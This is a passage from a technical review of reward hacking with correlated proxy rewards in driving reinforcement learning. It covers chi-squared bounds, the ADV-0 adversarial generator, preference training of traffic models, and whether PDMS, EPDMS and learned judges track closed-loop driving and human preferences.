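Training on the flawed proxy without a penalty gives a result 25 times as bad as the base policy's. With the best penalty, it achieves 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward.

### How far can the generator safely move?

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee from the correlation. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A new policy can raise its proxy score by earning more true reward or by seeking out situations where the error is positive. The second route has a limit. If $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ give how often the new and base policies encounter each combination of situation and action, the average error can rise by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where

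$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}}\right] - 1$$

is the chi-squared divergence between the two. Let $\tilde{\Delta}$ be the gain in proxy reward and $\Delta$ the gain in true reward, both in standard deviations. Then

$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde{\Delta} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

If the right-hand side of the bound is positive, the new policy is certain to beat the base policy. The bound requires that the new policy take only actions the base policy might also take.

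To apply this to ADV-0, we treat the original generator as the base policy and each candidate as a single action. Suppose $r$ is 0.785 and training makes the generator produce only the share of candidates that the proxy ranks as most harmful. The last column shows the gain if true and estimated returns follow the normal model. One standard deviation is about 7.5 points of return.

| Share kept | KL divergence | Chi-squared | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Normal model's true gain |
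|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| 1/8 | 2.08 | 7 | 1.65 | 0.01 | 1.29 |
| 1/32 | 3.47 | 31 | 2.25 | −1.52 | 1.77 |

The guarantee ends at about the best eighth. Beyond that, the attacks may keep getting more harmful, as the normal model predicts, or they may become milder than the original ones. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell which will happen, because it doesn't show where the proxy's errors are.

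### Why chi-squared instead of KL?

Preference training usually uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}})$ under the new policy, to limit how far a model moves. As the table shows, KL grows much more slowly than chi-squared. If 1% of the new generator's output is a kind of attack that the original produced once in a million candidates, KL rises by only about 0.08, while chi-squared rises by about 100. A KL penalty therefore does little to stop a generator from occasionally exploiting a rare, large error in the proxy.

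Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing the situations that policies reach, as well as their actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Penalizing only differences in actions did not improve on the base policy there, while penalizing differences in both situations and actions achieved most of the gain from training on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a generator that proposes a complete path in one decision, but the choice matters more for an ego policy, which makes 90 decisions in a nine-second scene.

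The advantage of chi-squared over KL was less consistent. In the traffic experiment, the best chi-squared version beat the best KL version by only 0.10 (−1.15 against −1.25), with standard deviations of about 0.05. A chi-squared penalty on situations alone scored −2.18, barely better than the base policy, and in a pandemic simulation KL gave the best result. The penalty strength for each method was also chosen using the true reward, which a developer relying on a proxy might not be able to measure.

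In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) criticize this way of choosing the penalty strength. They also found that the original method undertrains the network that estimates how far a policy has moved, so policies still reached situations that the base policy never visits. Training that network more thoroughly reduced this.

Their own method trains the policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. In the same notation, the gain under that reward is

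$$r\,\tilde{\Delta} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \tilde{\Delta}^2}.$$

For the best half of ADV-0's candidates, this gives a guaranteed gain of 0.25 instead of 0.23. But the two formulas reach zero at the same point, when $\tilde{\Delta}^2 = (1-r^2)\chi^2$. The newer formula therefore gives the size of the guaranteed gain more precisely, but it doesn't extend the range in which a gain is certain. It already describes the exact worst case, so extending that range requires knowing something about the proxy besides its correlation. Liu and colleagues do this in a variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and headway. The variant's advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing from training.

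Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, object to such penalties because staying close to a reference policy can also prevent real improvement. Their alternative checks each surprising experience before the agent learns from it. The agent trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without, and scores both using what it has learned so far. If the new experience lowers the score, the agent discards it. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, this did about as well as training on the true reward. The method needs an initial set of examples without hacking, and its reliability depends on the accuracy of the learned score. Driving researchers could do a similar check in the simulator by sampling attacks from the generator before and after an update and running both sets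 against the same ego.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts Laidlaw and colleagues' definition and notes that it is less strict than one from 2022, which rules out almost every proxy that isn't a rescaled copy of the true reward. The newer definition is more practical, but it accepts a proxy even if optimizing it brings only a tiny improvement.

### Over-optimization in traffic simulation

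*Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (Tian and Goel, 2025) provides evidence from driving. Tian and Goel trained a small model (1 million parameters) to generate eight seconds of realistic motion for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, then improved it with preference pairs that required no new human labels.

For each recorded scene, the model generates 64 possible futures. The method ranks them by their distance from the recording and pairs the 16 closest with the 16 farthest. To compute the distance, it describes each road user at each moment by five features: collision status, which has the largest weight, distance to the road boundary, clearance to others, control effort and speed. It then uses optimal transport to match the moments of the generated motion with those of the recording so that their total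 weighted difference is as small as possible. The model trains on these pairs of futures with a loss similar to DPO's.

Futures can also be ranked by average displacement error, the average distance in meters between generated and recorded positions. Tian and Goel tested this measure and the optimal-transport distance before any preference training. They generated 128 futures per scene, ranked them by each measure, and measured the realism of each successive group of 32. At first, realism improved as displacement error fell, but once the futures were reasonably realistic, it improved little with further reductions. As in the ten-attack example, displacement error separated bad candidates from decent ones but not decent ones from each other. The optimal-transport distance tracked realism over a wider range.

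The difference carried over to training:

| Model | Realism (higher is better) | Smallest displacement error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.721 | 1.398 |
| Ranked by displacement error | 0.714 | 1.379 |
| Ranked by optimal-transport distance | 0.739 | 1.413 |

Training on displacement error reduced that error but made the traffic less realistic. That counts as reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, though the drop in realism is small and the results have no error bars. The realism score also uses the same features as the optimal-transport distance, which gives that distance an advantage in this test.

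The choice of features also matters. Training on a distance based only on collisions gave a realism score of 0.724, compared with 0.710 for progress alone and 0.705 for comfort alone. The last two scores are below the untrained model's, which Tian and Goel attribute to more collisions.

They also varied the amount of preference data. Training with an average of half a pair per scene made the model worse than it was before training. Performance improved with more pairs, and the main results use 16 per scene. To see why, they tracked the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. With little data, realism fell as the model moved away from the original. With more data, the same amount of movement brought a larger improvement, but moving too far eventually reduced realism at every data size they describe.

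Tian and Goel call this over-optimization of an incomplete preference signal. With half a pair per scene, the model may fit the particular examples without learning what distinguishes good futures in general, and more pairs fix that. The eventual decline with plentiful data is harder to explain by overfitting. It could come from errors in the distance itself, or from taking all the pairs from the original model, since their labels provide little information about the futures that the trained model now generates.

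### What limits the problem in ADV-0?

ADV-0 keeps drawing its pairs from the current generator, so its labels cover the attacks the generator now produces. It also penalizes the generator for departing from the original traffic model and keeps refreshing the stored drives that the proxy uses to make its estimates.

The penalty is the KL term built into DPO, and it is very weak at ADV-0's $\beta$ of 0.05, as the trillion-fold change in odds calculated earlier shows. The small number of generator updates, about 48 per run, probably restrains the generator more than the penalty does.

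The ADV-0 paper justifies the penalty with a theorem that limits how much worse the ego can do in real traffic than against the generated attacks. The limit is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, but the constant multiplying it is very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, a KL divergence of 0.27 and a maximum value of only 50 points, the ego's return in real traffic could still be about 3,600 points lower. The theorem supports the direction of the penalty, but the limit is too loose to be useful at these settings.

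Refreshing the stored drives corrects some mistakes directly. Suppose the path of candidate B, the rolling cut-in from the street scene, crosses all five stored drives after 30 meters, so the proxy predicts a crash and a return of 20. When the ego faces B in training, it brakes in time and covers 30 meters. That drive replaces an old one, and the estimate for B rises to (4 × 20 + 30) / 5 = 22. After five such episodes, the estimate reaches the true return of 30.

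This correction takes time, because a scene comes up only about 28 times in a run and the generator keeps training in between. It also works mainly for attacks that the proxy wrongly scores as harmful, since these are likely to be chosen, which exposes the mistake. Attacks wrongly scored as harmless are seldom chosen, so the ego's responses to them may never enter the buffer. The lack of such corrections may partly explain the poor results with fixed preference pairs.

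### Does ADV-0's proxy get worse during training?

The most direct evidence comes from comparing attacks before and after preference training. Both sets use the same rule to choose from the candidates, so the main difference is the generator. Against a policy trained in recorded traffic, the original generator's attacks left the ego with an average return of 42.0, and the trained generators' attacks left it with 39.1. For a rule-based driver, the return fell from 45.7 to 40.0. These are simulator returns, so optimizing the proxy made the attacks more harmful, and there was no reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. But the proxy's agreement with simulator returns could have weakened considerably without the attacks becoming milder than the original ones.

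As the ego improves, the generator's attacks become less likely under the model of ordinary traffic. With preference training, 25% of the attacks fall into rare groups of trajectories, compared with 14% when ADV-0 only selects from the original generator's candidates.

The paper also reports a "KL drift" after 2 million steps, twice the usual training length. It is 0.27 for ADV-0, 0.18 for ADV-0 without preference training and 0.11 for CAT. This figure must include something besides the generator's movement, perhaps changes in the ego's policy, because CAT never trains its generator and would otherwise have a drift of zero. If the generator alone had drifted by 0.27, the change would be reassuringly small, about the same as discarding the mildest quarter of candidates. Even then, it could produce rare attacks that exploit large errors in the proxy, as the one-in-a-million example shows. None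 of the five ADV-0 runs diverged, which rules out a collapse in training but doesn't show that the proxy still ranked attacks well.

The ranking test uses candidates from the generator at four stages of training, so its correlation of 0.77 already reflects a good deal of optimization. However, the paper pools the stages and reports no trend. The average would be 0.77 whether the correlation stayed constant or fell from 0.86 to 0.80, 0.74 and 0.68 over the four stages. The reported spread between training runs doesn't help distinguish these cases.

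Splitting the existing results by stage would give 100 rankings per stage and require no new simulation. A decline in correlation could still have more than one cause, because the ego and its stored drives change along with the generator. To isolate the effect of optimization, researchers could use the ego and stored drives from the end of training and have the proxy separately rank candidates from the original and trained generators. A lower correlation on the trained generator's candidates would mean training had moved the generator toward attacks the proxy is worse at ranking.

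## Does the simulator's score reflect good driving?

The comparisons so far assume the simulator's scores are correct. If those scores favor poor driving, a policy trained with a proxy that reproduces them perfectly will learn to drive poorly.

Researchers can check whether a score correctly ranks whole planners or the trajectories within a single scene. Preference pairs depend on the ranking within scenes, but most of the evidence is about ranking planners.

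A score can rank planners correctly and still produce poor preference labels for individual scenes, because random errors cancel when averaged over many scenes. Suppose one planner's plans are better than another's by 2 points out of 100 in every scene, and the score measures that difference with a random error of 20 points. In a single scene, the better plan gets the higher score only 54% of the time. Over 10,000 scenes, the error in the average difference shrinks to 0.2 points, and the score almost always ranks the two planners correctly.

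### Predicting closed-loop results from short tests

PDMS covers four seconds of driving, starting from the human driver's position. A planner that controls the car for longer also has to recover from its own small errors. Closed-loop simulation tests this recovery, but it has to query the planner again at every step.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, propose a compromise with two stages:

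1. The planner receives a recorded scene and outputs a four-second plan. A simulator follows the plan while simple rule-based drivers control the other vehicles and respond to the ego. EPDMS scores the result.
2. The planner makes new plans from several positions around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds. These positions lie up to 2 meters to either side and 5 meters apart along the road. A 3D reconstruction of the scene supplies the camera images, all rendered in advance.

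The final score is

$$s = s_1 \sum_i w_i\, s_{2,i}, \qquad w_i \propto e^{-d_i^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

where $s_1$ is the score from stage 1, $s_{2,i}$ is the score from starting position $i$, and $d_i$ is the distance from that position to the point where the planner's own first plan ended. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1. With the default $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, and distances in meters, a position 1 meter from that point gets less than 1% of the weight of a position exactly on it. A planner therefore loses little for failing in situations it would not have reached.

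Cao and colleagues ran 83 planners through this two-stage test and through eight-second closed-loop drives in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic. The Pearson correlation between the two scores was 0.89, compared with 0.83 when the test used only one stage. Displacement error from the human's path had almost no correlation with the closed-loop results. The two-stage test needs an average of 13 plans per scene, while nuPlan needs 80.

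The 83 planners vary widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank. They include baselines as crude as driving at constant speed, and most of the others are variants of just four designs. The correlation also doesn't test the rendered images, because nuPlan gives these planners the exact positions of other road users. In a separate check, a camera-based planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on rendered images of the same scenes, so rendering seems to have little effect on the score. Its score fell to 44.2 when it started from the displaced positions.

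The two scores also use similar rules. For this comparison, Cao and colleagues dropped the parts of EPDMS that nuPlan can't compute in closed loop. A high correlation therefore shows that a short test can predict a longer one, but not that the rules describe good driving.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses published results for eight planners to compare NAVSIM, where traffic follows the recording, with Bench2Drive, where simulated traffic reacts to the ego vehicle.

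| NAVSIM measure | Spearman correlation with Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |

PDMS and Bench2Drive rank 25 of the 28 pairs of planners in the same order. But with only eight planners, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.90 runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The correlation also depends on including the weaker planners. Among the five with the highest PDMS, it is 0.60, and PDMS ranks three of the ten pairs in the opposite order to Bench2Drive.

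Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 for displacement error across seven planners, but the values in their table give −0.14. Both are weak, since a useful error measure would have a strongly negative correlation, with lower errors going with better driving.

Two of the three reversals involve SafeDrive, a planner that ranks third by PDMS but fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which leads to penalties for slow driving, but they took the driving scores from a version of Bench2Drive that reports slow driving separately, without lowering the score for it. SafeDrive also makes more progress in NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, the two planners that overtake it in Bench2Drive. It beats both on all four subscores in the table, so no reweighting of those subscores could reproduce the Bench2Drive order. The cause could be something that NAVSIM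 doesn't measure, such as errors that build up over a route, or differences in how developers trained each planner for the two benchmarks.

The planner from *DriveDPO*, trained on preference pairs labeled with PDMS, shows a similar pattern. Its PDMS of 90.0 is higher than Hydra-NeXt's 88.6 and VADv2's 89.3, but its Bench2Drive score of 62.0 is 12 to 14 points lower than theirs. Wang and colleagues left the planner out of their correlation, and its two scores may come from different configurations. Still, the scores are a reason to doubt that preference training on PDMS improves closed-loop driving as much as it improves PDMS.

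### Why do collision scores predict so little?

The eight planners' collision subscores all lie between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, so they do little to distinguish the planners. Their progress subscores vary more, from 78.7 to 91.3.

*iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that repeatedly refines 64 candidate plans and picks the one with the best predicted score. Guo and colleagues tested 20 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) on Bench2Drive, both against recorded traffic and in closed loop, where the traffic could react. The overall score against recorded traffic, which uses the PDMS formula, correlated positively with closed-loop driving, and so did the progress subscore. But the subscores for collisions and time to collision correlated negatively, so checkpoints that looked safer against recorded traffic tended to drive worse in closed loop.

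Guo and colleagues suggest that the recorded traffic may be responsible, because it doesn't react. If the ego needs to merge in front of a van in closed loop, the van slows a little and the merge succeeds, but the recorded van keeps its speed and drives into the ego. A checkpoint that merges loses points for a collision, while one that waits gets full marks but may never complete its route.

Other explanations are possible. Guo and colleagues took the checkpoints after training had stabilized, so the checkpoints' collision scores probably differ little. Bench2Drive sets aside only 50 recorded clips for testing, so a few collisions could determine how the checkpoints rank. The positive result for progress should also be interpreted cautiously. iPad's progress measure on Bench2Drive falls if the ego vehicle goes further than the expert driver, so it partly measures resemblance to the expert.

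A simple model can reconcile the weak positive correlation across planners with the negative one across checkpoints. Suppose planners differ in skill and in assertiveness. Skill improves both closed-loop driving and the collision score. Assertiveness helps in closed loop, at least up to a point, because the car gets through traffic, but it lowers the collision score against vehicles that never yield. If closed-loop performance is skill plus assertiveness, the collision score is skill minus assertiveness, and the two traits vary independently, then

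$$\text{correlation} = \frac{S - A}{S + A},$$

where $S$ is the variance in skill and $A$ the variance in assertiveness. Wang and colleagues compared different designs, which probably vary a lot in skill. If $S$ is three times $A$, the correlation is 0.5, close to their 0.45. Checkpoints of one model are probably similar in skill, and if $S$ is a third of $A$, the correlation is −0.5. The overall score can still correlate positively in both cases because it includes progress. Cao and colleagues' high correlation fits as well, since their planners vary even more in quality and their traffic reacts.

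Preference pairs may resemble iPad's checkpoints more than they resemble the eight planners. Two candidates from the same planner may differ mainly in how assertive they are. If the label then depends on whether a van replaying its recorded path would have hit the ego vehicle, training can teach the planner to wait when it should merge.

### Which plan would a person prefer?

In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) compare how EPDMS and people rank paths within a scene. They noticed that the human drivers in NAVSIM's recordings average only 0.90 to 0.92 on EPDMS, although their safety subscores are nearly perfect. Much of the loss comes from progress and lane keeping. A path fails the lane-keeping rule if it stays more than half a meter from the lane's center for over two seconds, even if the driver is passing a stopped truck. In the EPDMS average, lane keeping has a weight of 2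 and progress a weight of 5. If two paths are otherwise equal, the one that passes the lane-keeping rule scores higher unless its progress score is more than 0.4 lower.

Cao and colleagues' version of EPDMS waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene. Song and colleagues' scores evidently don't include this waiver, since human drivers would otherwise have perfect lane-keeping scores.

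They built 5,730 pairs, each with the human driver's trajectory and a stock one, and chose two kinds of pair on which they expected EPDMS to do badly. In the first kind, one trajectory gets further but breaks the lane-keeping rule. In the second, the stock trajectory gets further and both get full marks on everything else.

On the 1,166 test pairs, EPDMS agreed with the human label 41.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Song and colleagues deliberately selected difficult pairs, so this doesn't show that EPDMS misorders most pairs in general. In the progress-only pairs, the selection means that EPDMS always prefers the stock trajectory, so it agreed with the annotator only when the annotator did too, in 199 of 503 cases (40%).

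The two papers that use these labels give different accounts of how the labels were made. According to Song and colleagues, their main author labeled every test pair and discarded those that were too ambiguous. For the training pairs, they assumed that the human's path was better in every pair that involved lane keeping, and had GPT-5 label the progress-only pairs. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) write in *DriveJudge* that GPT-4 annotated the test pairs and humans then verified them. Song and colleagues' account is probably correct, since it is more detailed and describes their own work, and this would mean that "human preference" here is the judgment of one researcher.

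Both groups trained vision-language models to judge the pairs. The table shows how often each method matched the labels on the original test pairs and on the 862 pairs that Sun and colleagues kept after removing ambiguous ones.

| Method | Original 1,166 pairs | Remaining 862 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| Always the human's path | 78.2% | 70.5% |
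| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge | – | 82.8% |

(The two figures for GPT-5 are identical, so Sun and colleagues may have copied theirs from the earlier paper without running a new test.)

DriveCritic receives camera images, a map with both paths drawn on it, and the scores for progress and lane keeping. It writes out its reasoning and picks a path. Its accuracy is about 21 points higher than GPT-5's, but a rule that always picks the human's path would do slightly better. DriveCritic's input doesn't identify the human's path, but the model could have learned to recognize human-looking paths, because they are the preferred choice in every lane-keeping pair in its training data. A test on pairs of machine-generated plans would show whether it can judge driving without that clue.

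Some of the gain may also come from learning the annotator's standards. When Song and colleagues gave GPT-5 instructions based on their labeling guidelines for progress-only pairs, its accuracy rose to 82%. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit from a well-written prompt.

DriveCritic's choice also depends on the order in which the two paths appear. When Song and colleagues swapped them, it picked the same path only 81.8% of the time. Running it in both orders and discarding the pairs where its choice changes would raise the share of correct labels from 76% to about 82%.

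### Letting a model choose the rules

DriveJudge uses a vision-language model to select which of seven EPDMS rules are relevant to a scene. Ordinary code then does the geometry and computes a score from those rules alone. Near roadworks, for example, the model might exclude the lane-keeping rule. To train the model, Sun and colleagues asked people whether recorded driving was reasonable. If people approved of the driving but a rule gave it a low score, the researchers treated that rule as irrelevant to the scene.

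With this training alone, the smaller of two DriveJudge models reached 58.8% accuracy on the preference pairs, barely above EPDMS. Reinforcement learning on labeled pairs then raised its accuracy to 80.6%, so most of the improvement came from training on preferences.

The published counts also suggest that the annotator had preferred the human's path in every ambiguous pair that Sun and colleagues removed. The annotator preferred the human's path in 912 of the original 1,166 pairs. Among the 862 that remain, always choosing the human's path is right 70.5% of the time, which is 608 pairs. The total and the number of pairs favoring the human's path therefore both fell by 304, as they would if every removed pair favored the human's path, though Sun and colleagues may also have changed some labels.

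The same number, 304, appears in Song and colleagues' data as the count of progress-only pairs in which the annotator preferred the slower, human path. If those are the removed pairs, the faster path is preferred in all remaining progress-only pairs, and EPDMS ranks them all correctly. This would explain nearly all of its rise from 41.4% to 56.5%. It fits Sun and colleagues' example of an ambiguous pair, in which one path creeps forward and the other stays put. DriveJudge's 82.8% would then be little evidence of whether the model can recognize a good reason to go slowly.

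Sun and colleagues also tested DriveJudge on 1,083 short clips of human driving. People had judged 23.3% of the clips unreasonable. Given one reasonable and one unreasonable clip, DriveJudge scored the reasonable one higher 78.9% of the time, compared with 57.7% for EPDMS. This is better evidence that choosing the rules helps, although the clips again come from recordings in which human drivers scored low under the rules. The clips in each pair usually come from different scenes, so the result doesn't directly measure the quality of preference labels.

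In their last experiment, Sun and colleagues scored eight versions of existing planners with both EPDMS and DriveJudge. The two scores ordered 27 of the 28 pairs of planners the same way, giving a Spearman correlation of 0.98. But their accuracy on the difficult trajectory pairs differs so much that they must order many of those pairs differently. That a score ranks planners well is therefore weak evidence that it can label preference pairs.

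Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, use a more direct measure of agreement with people. The coefficient is

$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that the score and the person order the same way, $Q$ the number they order oppositely, $X$ the number tied only by the score and $Y$ the number tied only by the person. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so EPDMS gets −0.17 on the original test pairs and DriveCritic gets 0.52. Accounting for ties is useful with PDMS, which gives 0 to every plan that hits another vehicle.

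In a small study, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to tune a reward for a simulated moon landing. Policies trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient while tuning, and 20% otherwise. Driving researchers could tune the weights in PDMS the same way, but Muslimani and colleagues' only driving experiments use a racing game.

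### Repeated runs and real roads

NAVSIM's scoring is deterministic, but Cao and colleagues warn that even a newer version of a standard numerical library can change the results, which is one reason they run an official leaderboard.

Bench2Drive results vary more. Wang and colleagues mention differences of about 5 points between runs of the same model with different random seeds, though they don't give the underlying data. If 5 points is the standard deviation of a single run's score, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 7. The three reversals between PDMS and Bench2Drive involve gaps of 6, 7 and 9 points, so they could all be due to chance.

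Changing the scoring rules can affect the score as much as changing the seed. Hydra-NeXt scores 73.9 when Bench2Drive reports slow driving separately, and 65.9 when slow driving lowers the driving score.

Agreement between two simulators also says little about the road. Cao and colleagues don't claim that their score predicts real-world performance, and Guo and colleagues list the lack of real-world closed-loop tests as a limitation of their work. Nor can one infer the missing correlation by linking the known ones. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation between a short test and a simulator, and $r_{23}$ the correlation between that simulator and the road, the correlation between the short test and the road can be as low as

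$$r_{12}\,r_{23} - \sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)}.$$

The correlation between pseudo-simulation and nuPlan is 0.89. If nuPlan's correlation with road performance were 0.80, pseudo-simulation's correlation with road performance could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.99.

Labels for individual pairs are even harder to check on the road. Developers can drive two planners for thousands of miles and compare their records, but they can't replay the same moment of traffic with a different plan. On a test track, they could stage the same cut-in for each candidate plan, drive each plan several times, and compare the outcomes with the simulator's ranking.
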